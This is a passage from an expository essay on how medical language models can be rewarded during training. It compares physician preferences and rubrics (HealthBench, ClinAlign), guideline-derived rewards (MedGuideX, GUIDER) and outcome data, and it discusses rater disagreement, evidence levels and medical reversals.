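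In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates good answers, with DPO, which also uses bad ones. They fine-tuned two small language models and then applied DPO. On open-ended versions of medical licensing questions, one model's accuracy rose from 7% to 28% with imitation and to 36% with DPO. The other's rose from 22% to 33% and then to 40%. The models evidently learned something from bad answers that they hadn't learned from good ones alone.

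However, the preferred answers in that part of the experiment came from the exam's answer key rather than from physicians, and the rejected ones were wrong options drawn at random. In a separate test on summaries of hospital notes, GPT-4 wrote the preferred text and a weaker model wrote the rejected text. When the task was to sort patients' messages, the preferred answers did come from a physician's judgement, but only one physician's. A model trained with DPO learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, whether or not a physician chose between them.

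### Rubrics from physicians

A physician's choice between two answers doesn't show the reason for it. Rubrics are appealing partly because they list the criteria for a good answer. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it over a year. Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

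For the 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, a rubric in this style might give 7 points for stating her risk of stroke, 5 for explaining the risk of bleeding and 3 for asking what matters most to her. It might subtract 8 for claiming that aspirin would protect her as well as an anticoagulant. An answer that covers both risks but makes the aspirin claim would score 4 points out of 15, or 27%.

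For their ClinAlign project, Lyu and colleagues turned comparisons of chatbot answers into rubrics, producing a dataset of 7,034 training examples called HealthRubrics. They started with 103,575 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with competing answers, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the medical ones. Three physicians then chose between the answers to each question. They were unanimous 55.2% of the time and otherwise split two to one, so any two of them agreed on about 70% of the questions. They agreed with the original users, who were mostly lay people, 60% to 64% of the time, so physicians' preferences do differ from other people's, but not by much.

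GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each example, using the question, both answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked it, and they repeated this until they agreed. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The work took the 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173. That averages less than five and a half minutes per example, or about one minute for each of the three choices, the correction and the check.

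The researchers also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 could use these principles to write rubrics for new questions without a physician. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the different kinds of rubric. The small model wrote eight answers to each question, and a larger model graded them.

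| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Medical reasoning | Medical safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
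| Written from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 61.3 |

On the hard questions, the draft rubrics alone added 16.0 points, and the physicians' corrections added another 1.7. The physicians also influenced the drafts, because GPT-5.1 had been shown which answer they preferred. The experiment didn't include drafts written without that information, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the preferences. For medical reasoning, the drafts added nothing and the corrections added 6.9 points, but the corrections lowered the score for safety and ethics by 3.6.

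The largest improvement was in creative writing, which is unrelated to medicine. The model presumably learned to follow instructions, cover what the user asked about and organise its answer, which helps with a short story as much as with a question about chest pain. Lyu and colleagues likewise conclude that training on rubrics mainly makes answers more helpful and safer, and they report no consistent improvement in multi-step reasoning.

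### How much do physicians agree?

To check GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same kind of judgement. They saw a conversation and an answer and said whether the answer met one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, which is higher than it sounds, because they said yes 77% of the time and two people who said yes at random that often would disagree in only 35% of cases.

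Borgohain and Mariathas then split the variation in these yes-or-no labels by source. Only 2.4% of the variance depended on which physician was judging, so few graders were unusually strict or lenient. Another 15.8% depended on the criterion, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case. The medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the length of the answer explained very little about where physicians disagreed.

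The 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed about, so the researchers are too pessimistic in treating it all as noise in the physicians' judgement. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. Here that is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the total. More than 20 of the 81.8 percentage points therefore probably reflect differences between the answers themselves.

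In a separate exercise, physicians had marked whether each of 711 conversations involved uncertainty, and of what kind. When the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty (2.55 times the odds). When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, nearly the same as with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit that nobody knows, while missing facts lead each of them to imagine a different patient. If a question about anticoagulants doesn't give the woman's age, one physician may picture a 50-year-old and another an 85-year-old.

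Fuller case descriptions should therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, since these categories explained only 3.4% of it. Some of the rest may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined the same breast biopsies and repeated a diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53% of the time.

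Individual standards can matter much more when the criteria are broad. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. Only 27% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the answers. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised this to 53%, which is still poor for decisions about safety. Ratings of answers about suicide and self-harm varied more than those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where a mistake is less likely to be fatal.

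Much of this disagreement was deliberate. On a scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another, whose ratings averaged 3.8, was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested seeing someone who does. Both positions are reasonable, but their average is a standard that neither psychiatrist holds, and a reward model trained on it would favor answers halfway between the two. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is, but their ratings do show that some of what looks like noise is disagreement about what a chatbot is for.

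### Agreement without accuracy

Even if physicians agreed with each other and GPT-4.1 agreed with them, that agreement would not show how accurate its grading was. Kaul and Khurshid took the 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two physicians and GPT-4.1 had judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The answers had been checked only against opinion, so Kaul and Khurshid invented two answer keys that both fit the same labels.

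| Verdicts | Cases | Who is right under key 1 | Who is right under key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and both physicians agree | 3,380 | All three | All three |
| The physicians disagree with each other | 1,258 | One physician | GPT-4.1 and one physician |
| The physicians agree, and GPT-4.1 differs | 467 | Both physicians | GPT-4.1 |
| **Accuracy of GPT-4.1** | | **66.2%** | **100%** |
| **Accuracy of the physicians** | | **87.7%** | **78.5%** |

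GPT-4.1 is wrong whenever the verdicts aren't unanimous under the first key, and never wrong under the second. Neither key is likely to be correct, but the labels are consistent with both, so a developer can't use them to tell whether the grader is much worse or much better than a physician.

GPT-4.1's accuracy could be even lower than 66%, because both keys assume that the three judges are right whenever they agree. If all three are wrong in a tenth of those 3,380 cases, its accuracy under the first key falls to about 60%. The pattern of agreement among three judges is enough to estimate the accuracy of each if they make their mistakes independently, but two physicians with similar training and a language model trained on the same textbooks probably don't.

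The problem is worse when researchers check one model only against another. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as the grader for ClinAlign because its verdicts matched GPT-4.1's 87.6% of the time. OpenAI had compared GPT-4.1 with physicians, and the physicians only with one another, so none of these comparisons tested verdicts against patient outcomes.

### The limits of a larger panel

An obvious remedy is to ask more physicians. Suppose that each member of a panel estimates the chance that a patient on an anticoagulant will have a serious bleed in the next five years. The expected squared error of the panel's average is

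b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where n is the number of physicians and b is the profession's average error over all patients. If physicians overestimate the risk by 10 percentage points on average, b is 0.1. The spread of an individual physician's errors around that average is σ, and ρ is the correlation between two physicians' errors about the same patient. That correlation is positive if, for example, a frail appearance alarms them all. With b = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the error breaks down like this:

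| Physicians | Bias over all patients, b² | Error shared on this patient, σ²ρ | Individual error, σ²(1 − ρ)/n | Total | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 22 points |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 16 points |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.022 | 15 points |

A panel of ten physicians achieves 90% of the improvement over a single physician that any panel could. But asking every physician in the world would still leave a typical error of 15 percentage points, because averaging removes individual errors but not the two kinds of shared error. A reward model trained on the panel's verdicts reproduces these shared errors, as Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians did.

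The formula also shows why measuring disagreement can't reveal the problem. The average squared difference between two physicians' estimates is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which doesn't depend on b and shrinks as ρ rises. If ρ rose from 0.3 to 0.8, perhaps because the physicians had all learned from the same teacher, this difference would fall from 0.056 to 0.016. The physicians would appear far more reliable, but the error of an unlimited panel would almost double, from 0.022 to 0.042. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that a larger panel would remove. Estimating b and ρ requires data on patient outcomes, which neither HealthBench nor HealthRubrics includes.

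### What physicians write and what they do

A panel might still be worth its cost if it supplied bedside knowledge that no document contains. Kaul and Khurshid tested this on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark with 525 conversations that medical professionals started and 1,135 criteria that physicians set. They excluded 150 criteria about matters such as formatting, used a language model to search for each of the rest in guidelines and similar authoritative documents, and then inspected the results by hand.

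Kaul and Khurshid found a supporting passage in the document for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, or 89%, which they reduce to 86% to allow for errors. Only 28 criteria contradicted the document. Yet physicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, according to large studies they cite. They suspect that physicians who have to grade an answer in the abstract fall back on official documents and leave out much of what they know from experience. They also mention a study in which physicians seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives.

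But the two percentages measure different things. A criterion counts as supported if any passage backs it up, and it's easy to find support for "ask about chest pain". The figure for practice may be lower partly because some physicians are out of date and others know the recommendation but lack the time to carry it out. The gap is therefore weak evidence that physicians hide their real opinions when they grade, and better evidence that, on clinical facts, these criteria give a developer little beyond what the guidelines contain.

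Physicians also ask for more in their criteria than they include in their own answers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark with 30 physician-written criteria for every case. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%. More than half of the physicians involved were still in training, but the result on HealthBench Professional is similar. According to the launch figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0.

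A model trained on physicians' rubrics learns to write everything down, because it gets credit only for what it writes. A physician writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows. Fuller answers may be what a patient alone at home needs, but the physicians who wrote the rubrics don't answer questions that way, and the added detail shouldn't be mistaken for better medical judgement.

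### Where preferences work best

The case for preferences is strongest when a person's reaction is a large part of what makes an answer good. When clinicians on MedArena explained their choices between answers meant for patients, 60% of their reasons concerned presentation and clarity. A hospital record might show that a patient stopped taking a drug, but it would rarely show that the explanation was confusing. Experts can also agree about some aspects of kindness if the question is specific enough. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on how far an answer soothed the user, 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem and 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user had said. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed much less when they rated empathy and validation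 on a single scale.

Knowing when to ask a question is another skill that outcome data can hardly teach. If a chatbot recommends a painkiller without asking about kidney disease, most users won't be harmed, and the advice will look fine in their records. A physician who reads the conversation can spot the omission immediately. But in HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 30.0% of the judgements about whether an answer sought enough context, the highest rate for any group of criteria. A developer might do better to have physicians list the facts that would change the advice, then reward the model for asking about them.

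Preferences are also quick to collect. At ClinAlign's rate, 1,000 new examples would take about 90 hours of physicians' time and cost a little over $2,000. If a regulator withdraws a drug, physicians can start correcting answers about it the next day, whereas five-year survival data take at least five years to collect. Speed is most useful for correcting mistakes that any competent physician would recognise, because the error physicians share is likely to be small in those cases.

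Some patients are so unusual that nobody has useful outcome data about them. Kaul and Khurshid describe a 28-year-old woman with a rare metabolic disorder who was hospitalized nine times in a year with an inflamed pancreas. Her physicians found a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis and tried a cystic fibrosis drug that regulators had not approved for her condition, and the attacks stopped. One recovery doesn't prove that the drug was responsible, but the physicians' reasoning was the best guide available. They were specialists who had studied her case, though, and a panel of three physicians with a minute each might well have voted against the drug.

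## Are clinical guidelines a better standard than individual physicians?

The physicians who supplied preferences for ClinAlign had about a minute for each judgement and were not asked for their evidence. A clinical guideline committee may take years, and it must search the literature and grade the evidence behind each recommendation. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the committee should therefore be better than rewarding it for agreeing with three of these physicians, but whether it is depends on how much of the guideline rests on evidence and how well a general recommendation fits the individual patient.

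### How a committee grades its evidence

A guideline committee starts with a question, such as whether an anticoagulant does more good than harm in atrial fibrillation. Reviewers look for the relevant studies, extract the results and decide how far to trust them, often using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) explains that evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, which reviewers lower if the trials had a high risk of bias or gave inconsistent or imprecise results. Evidence from other kinds of study starts lower. The committee then weighs benefits against harms and makes a recommendation. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a computer-assisted version of this process, which brings in experts when the extracted data are inconsistent or the ratings of certainty diverge.

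American cardiology guidelines grade their evidence by letter. *Majority of clinical cardiology guidelines based on ‘less-than-optimal’ evidence*, in Cardiovascular Business, defines Level A as several randomised trials or a meta-analysis, Level B as a single randomised trial or non-randomised studies, and Level C as expert consensus, case studies or the usual standard of care. The guideline committee grades the strength of each recommendation separately, so it can strongly recommend something based on opinion alone.

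### Turning recommendations into rewards

The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for choosing a scan. Its panels rate each procedure for each kind of patient as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, and give their reasons. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, trained a small language model on these ratings, using about 1,800 entries for 30 conditions. In the simplest version, the model earned one reward for the right rating and another for using the required format. In a more elaborate version, the reward for the rating also depended on the explanation:

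reward = (1 if the rating is right, otherwise 0) × average similarity to the panel's reasons

For each of the panel's reasons, a program finds the most similar sentence in the model's explanation. If the panel gave two reasons and the best matches score 0.8 and 0.6, a correct rating receives their average, 0.7. A wrong rating receives 0, regardless of the explanation's quality.

About 64% of the ratings were "usually not appropriate", so a model could be right most of the time by always choosing that one. Tziakouri and Menolascina therefore report macro F1, which measures accuracy on each of the three ratings separately and averages the results. Always choosing the most common rating would score about 26%. The simplest version scored 33.5% and the elaborate one 51.6%. Two thirds of that improvement came from adding summaries of the panel's cited studies to the question, which raised the score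 to 45.6% with the reward unchanged.

These test questions covered the same 30 conditions as the training questions. Some of what the elaborate version learned carried over to four new conditions, where it scored 44.5%, but a model about 50 times larger scored 51.7% with no training on the criteria.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned guidelines into computer programs. They started with 37,970 documents and kept 841 American guidelines. A language model extracted the recommendations and rewrote each as a decision tree, which the researchers converted into a short Python function. Each function takes facts about a patient and returns what the guideline prescribes. For example, NICE's rule for atrial fibrillation would become a function that adds up the patient's points and returns "offer an anticoagulant" if the total is 2 or more. After automated checks, 2,793 functions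 remained.

These functions can produce almost any number of practice questions. A program chooses the patient's details, runs the function and stores the output as the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the output, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the response is in the wrong format.

Shen and colleagues also wrote what they call counterfactual questions. Suppose the American guideline recommends an anticoagulant for a 70-year-old woman, and the question leaves out whether she has high blood pressure. Her age and sex give her 2 points and the recommendation requires 3, so if she has no other risk factors, her blood pressure must be high. If she were 60, she would lose the point for age, and the guideline would only call the drug reasonable. To earn the reward, a model must infer the missing fact, show that it fits the original recommendation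 and predict the new one. The function can check all of this exactly, because the question is about the rule. It can't compute what would have happened to this woman without the drug. The final model learned from these questions only by imitating worked answers, and its reinforcement learning used the simpler questions.

The researchers tested several ways of using guidelines with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The scores are averages over four benchmarks that none of the methods used as training data:

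| Use of guidelines | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| Further training on the guidelines' text | 48.5% |
| Looking up guideline passages when answering | 54.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a language model judging agreement with guidelines | 56.2% |
| MedGuideX | 58.8% |

Training on the text made the model worse, so practice applying the rules evidently helped more than further exposure to their wording. But the researchers chose the final model from several versions saved during training, using scores on two of the four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 8.7 and 6.9 points on those two and by 3.6 and 3.0 on the others. The smaller gains are probably a better guide to how well the method would work on new material. Three of the benchmarks ask for a diagnosis and the fourth is a medical exam, so the higher scores are only weak evidence that the model recommends better treatment.

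Language models did the extraction and much of the checking, so some functions may misstate their guidelines. Training would then teach those mistakes consistently. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) tests VerClin, a system that checks a model's reasoning against rules derived from guidelines. VerClin did better than ordinary guideline look-up on care consultations and documentation but worse on questions about medical research. That evaluation doesn't cover errors in the rules either.

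### Rewarding each step

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so it seems sensible to reward its reasoning steps too. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) tried this in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, using cancer guidelines, which set out a path of conditions to check and actions to take. The table gives their results for one small model, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy measures how often its final answers were right, and adherence measures how closely its reasoning followed the guideline.

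| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating answers, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitating both, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER, the researchers' own method | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model a guideline path for each case improved its adherence by 18 points but lowered its accuracy by 14 points. Bhatt and Zitnik offer two explanations. A guideline's path may stop at a test or an eligibility criterion when the question requires something further. Several paths to one decision may also be valid, and training on only one penalises the others.

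Their method, GUIDER, uses the reward

A + 0.2 × A × P

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P measures how well the model's steps match the guideline. Since A multiplies P, good steps earn nothing if they lead to a wrong answer. To calculate P, the system generates four candidate paths and measures how many words each shares with the model's own path. Candidates that cover more of the stored path count for more.

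This is somewhat more flexible than comparing the model's steps with the stored path alone. But the candidates still get credit for covering that one path, so a valid route through a different guideline may earn little. Counting shared words is also crude, since "start anticoagulant" and "begin blood thinner" mean the same thing but have no words in common.

GUIDER also did better than training on answers alone on three benchmarks that weren't used for its training questions. It scored 22.3 out of 50 on the first, compared with 20.5, and 1.9 and 2.4 out of 5 on the other two, compared with 1.8 on both. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger general model, scored 2.8 and 2.6 on those two. These results show that the training helps with unfamiliar guideline questions, but the benchmarks don't measure whether following the guidelines helps patients.

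### The case for graded and versioned guidelines

None of these rewards depends on the quality of the evidence. A model gets the same reward for agreeing with a committee's opinion as for agreeing with the result of ten trials. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) propose changing this. They object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion, which may build in regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. They also point out that it covers little on neglected tropical diseases and that its criteria can conflict with the guidelines of the patient's region.

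One proposal would link each criterion in a rubric to a guideline whose versions are on record, and give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. Local circumstances could override a recommendation, for example if a clinic can't do the regular blood tests that warfarin requires. Data on patient outcomes would be added as they became available. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the proposal draws on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but the researchers did not evaluate it, so there is no evidence yet that a model trained this way would give better advice.

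In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built something similar for testing models. They consider hand-written rubrics subjective and hard to produce in large numbers, so they had software write the rubrics from an American lung cancer guideline and the evidence around it. For each question, the software defines the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome, then searches the evidence and writes criteria with citations. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. Clinicians agreed with the software's work 90% of the time, but this check again relies on expert opinion.

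The questions come in four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual recall, 0.70 on explanation and 0.68 on decisions that the guideline covers, but only 0.45 on questions where the evidence was sparse or conflicting. Every other model scored below 0.35 on those questions. There were only seven of them, though, and a rubric drawn from a guideline is least reliable where the guideline has little evidence behind it. A low score there could mean that the model reasoned badly or that its answer differed from a debatable one in the rubric.

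Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, documented the link to evidence more carefully. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each medical claim is linked to a specific version of a source and the supporting passage. Ten models answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the questions about guideline content correctly, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the points on cases built from real laboratory reports, where the model had to identify the problem unprompted.

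The two kinds of task differ in format as well as difficulty, and some criteria required the model to name its source, so the size of the gap may be misleading. Even so, these models already know what the guidelines recommend, and rewarding them for reciting it would teach them almost nothing. They need to learn which recommendation applies to a patient whose record doesn't state the clinical question. MedGuideX only partly trains this skill, because its program supplies all the relevant facts.

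### How much of a guideline is opinion?

A 2009 review of cardiology guidelines by Tricoci and colleagues found that only 11% of recommendations had level A evidence, the strongest grade, according to NEJM Clinician. Ten years later, Fanaroff and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, found that of 2,930 American recommendations, 8.5% had level A evidence, 50.0% level B and 41.5% level C, according to Physician's Weekly. A decade of further trials had not raised the level A share, perhaps partly because committees kept adding recommendations on questions that nobody had tested.

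For about two in five of these recommendations, rewarding a model for following the guideline largely means rewarding it for agreeing with a committee of experts. The committee has had time to read and argue, which should remove many careless mistakes. But its members can still share an error, which a good trial could expose because its result doesn't depend on what they expected.

The count may make guidelines look weaker than they are. It gives a recommendation about a rare complication the same weight as one that affects millions of patients, and committees may have better evidence on common decisions. Some level C recommendations are also so obviously sensible that nobody would run a trial to test them. On the other hand, cardiology has many large trials, and many other specialties probably have less evidence.

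Grading the reward by evidence, as Mutisya and colleagues suggest, would help, but it is harder than it looks. If a developer wrote the same number of training questions for every American cardiology recommendation, there would be almost five level C questions for each level A question. Each level C question would need about a fifth of the weight of a level A question for the two groups to have equal influence.

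Multiplying the rewards for level C questions by 0.2 may have no effect. MedGuideX, GUIDER and the radiology project all use GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to one question and learns from how their rewards compare. In the version that Bhatt and Zitnik describe, a program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the results are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If they earn 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0 instead, the average and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the results are the same.

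Within a rubric, weights would let a criterion backed by trials count for more than one based on opinion when grading the same answer. For questions with a single right answer, a developer could instead include fewer questions based on level C evidence. The developer could also reward the model for telling the patient that the evidence is weak, which would preserve information that a lower weight loses.

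### When trials overturn accepted practice

Physicians sometimes adopt a treatment widely, and a good trial later shows that it is no better than what came before, or than doing less. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) calls this a medical reversal. It identified 396 reversals among 3,017 trials of medical practices published in three leading journals, mostly from 2003 to 2017.

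Those reversals came from 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% led to a reversal. The same calculation for cancer journals, using the figures in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, gives 64 reversals among 495 trials, or 13%. These percentages don't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results.

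Guidelines recommended some of these practices. National stroke guidelines, for example, recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events such as skin damage occurred in 5% of those who wore them and 1% of those who didn't. A model rewarded for following the guideline before that trial would have learned to recommend a treatment that was useless and sometimes harmful.

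Some cases on the list are less clear. The researchers also count regular mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal, based on a trial of 160,921 women. The trial's best estimate was 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a plausible range from 34% fewer to 4% more. That result doesn't establish a benefit or rule out a useful one. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, and the rest had an inconclusive review or none.

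Guideline committees sometimes withdraw their advice. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 129 guidelines that appeared in at least two editions between 1990 and 2019 and found 11 reversals. The count includes only advice that a committee turned against without offering a replacement, so it misses many ordinary changes. A low number could mean the original advice was sound or that nobody tested it again.

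Individual experts can be even slower than guidelines to take up new evidence. *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (Antman and colleagues, 1992) compared trial results for heart attack treatments with the advice in review articles and textbook chapters from the same period. It recalculated the combined result for a treatment at the point when each new trial had appeared, which showed what an expert could have known in any given year. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, the experts had overlooked both effective treatments and dangerous ones over 30 years. For example, they were slow to recommend drugs that dissolve clots.

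This is strong evidence for guidelines over individual physicians, at least where trials exist. The experts were writing for publication and had time to consult the literature, so their record is more worrying than if they had been giving quick opinions. They lacked a systematic way to collect and combine the trials, which a modern guideline committee is supposed to have. But a committee's summary starts to go out of date as soon as it is published.

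### Two patients the documents didn't fit

A guideline can be right about most patients and still lead to bad advice for one of them. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, heart failure and low potassium. She had swollen feet and an unsteady gait, and she often missed her tablets. A scan showed her heart had weakened. Kaul and Khurshid entered her case into OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and other medical literature.

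OpenEvidence proposed increasing her diuretic, furosemide, to clear the fluid from her feet, and adding two new drugs for her heart. The physician who treated her attributed the swelling to diltiazem, a heart drug she was taking that can make the feet swell. She took furosemide for the swelling, but it made her low potassium worse. Physicians call it a *prescribing cascade* when one drug causes a symptom that is then treated with another drug. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and switched another drug to a once-daily version. The treatment worked for both her heart and her feet.

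Two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also failed to spot the cascade, although they identified the missed tablets as important. Kaul and Khurshid think guidelines contribute to such mistakes because they usually base prescriptions on the patient's present condition. Spotting a cascade requires reviewing the order in which the drugs and symptoms appeared and considering whether an earlier decision was wrong.

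The case is a warning, but it doesn't show that guideline-grounded training must fail. It involves one patient, chosen to make a point, and the products looked up documents, which is different from training on a guideline-grounded reward. OpenEvidence's answer did address the weaker heart correctly. A reward function could also contain the rule "before treating swollen feet, check whether a drug is causing them". But somebody has to think of each rule first, and patients can have more combinations of drugs and illnesses than any committee can list.

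The other case is the young woman whose attacks of pancreatitis stopped after her physicians tried ivacaftor, the cystic fibrosis drug. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and marked "ineffective" as the right answer, although they think the right answer is "effective, with low certainty". The question still passed two automatic checks they copied from RxQA, a set of test questions based on drug labels. In these checks, Google's Gemini model receives the drug's official label and judges whether the marked answer is right and whether the other answers are wrong.

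A drug label is a legal document that limits what the manufacturer may claim. It doesn't cover *off-label* use, which means prescribing a drug for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. Off-label use accounts for 30% to 80% of prescriptions in some fields. Gemini treated the absence of this woman's condition from the label as evidence that the drug wouldn't work.

Kaul and Khurshid tested whether Gemini was just being cautious. When they attached the published report of her case, it chose "effective, with low certainty". When they kept the report but substituted an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, it correctly answered that the drug would be ineffective. Gemini could therefore reason about the drug well enough once it had the right document.

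RxQA's developers also had pharmacists verify the questions, and a pharmacist might have caught this one. But the same mistake could easily enter a reward. If a program scores every treatment missing from a document as wrong, the model learns that undocumented treatments don't work. A safer design would put questions the document doesn't cover in a separate category and give no reward either way.

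### Audits, updates and lawsuits

Developers who use guidelines can fairly reply to much of this that a guideline's errors are easier to trace than a physician's. Anyone can look up a recommendation, the studies behind it and the grade the committee gave them, whereas it can be impossible to find out why a physician's preference is wrong. If a trial overturns the advice on compression stockings, a developer with records like those of Zhao and colleagues can find every criterion that depends on that advice. Physicians can also see where a model departed from the guideline or followed it too rigidly if the model sets out its steps, as GUIDER's does.

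Guidelines can change faster than they usually do. *GUIDE* cites Australian Covid-19 guidelines that were updated weekly. A system that looks up guidelines can use a new version at once, but a model trained on the old version needs more training. Retraining isn't a large obstacle for a small model. Training MedGuideX took about 49 hours on eight graphics cards, and a developer would need to rewrite only the functions affected by the update.

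Hospitals may also refuse to use a model that contradicts official advice without giving a reason, so agreement with guidelines could be a minimum condition for deployment. Kaul and Khurshid accept this as the current situation but want medical AI to improve on guidelines and eventually help write them. A developer can treat guidelines as a minimum by requiring a model to identify the standard recommendation and explain any departure from it, without giving the highest reward to the answer that departs least.

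The choice of guideline still matters. Bhatt and Zitnik warn that the guidelines they used come mainly from high-income countries and may include disputed demographic factors. One such factor is the point that the stroke score adds for being female.

Physicians in the United States also have a legal reason to follow guidelines, because doing so may protect them against a malpractice claim. According to Kaul and Khurshid, guidelines don't bind physicians, and the American Law Institute recently clarified their role in its restatement of the law on negligence. Departing from a guideline isn't in itself malpractice, and courts have also held that drug labels don't set the standard of care. These rules apply to physicians, and they don't settle whether a developer could defend a model's advice in the same way.

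Kaul and Khurshid worry that guideline-based answers will be easy to defend without being accurate, because guidelines protect only the physicians who follow them. If the 87-year-old woman had come to harm, a physician who had given her more furosemide could have pointed to the guidelines, while the physician who gave her less would have had to explain the cascade.

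## How can a model be trained on what happened to patients?

The best argument for cutting the 87-year-old woman's furosemide is that her feet and heart got better, whatever the guidelines recommended. A model can also learn from results like hers. This is easiest when the model only has to make a prediction, because the patient's record eventually contains the right answer. Models trained this way have already exposed errors that experts shared.

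### Pain that the X-ray grade missed

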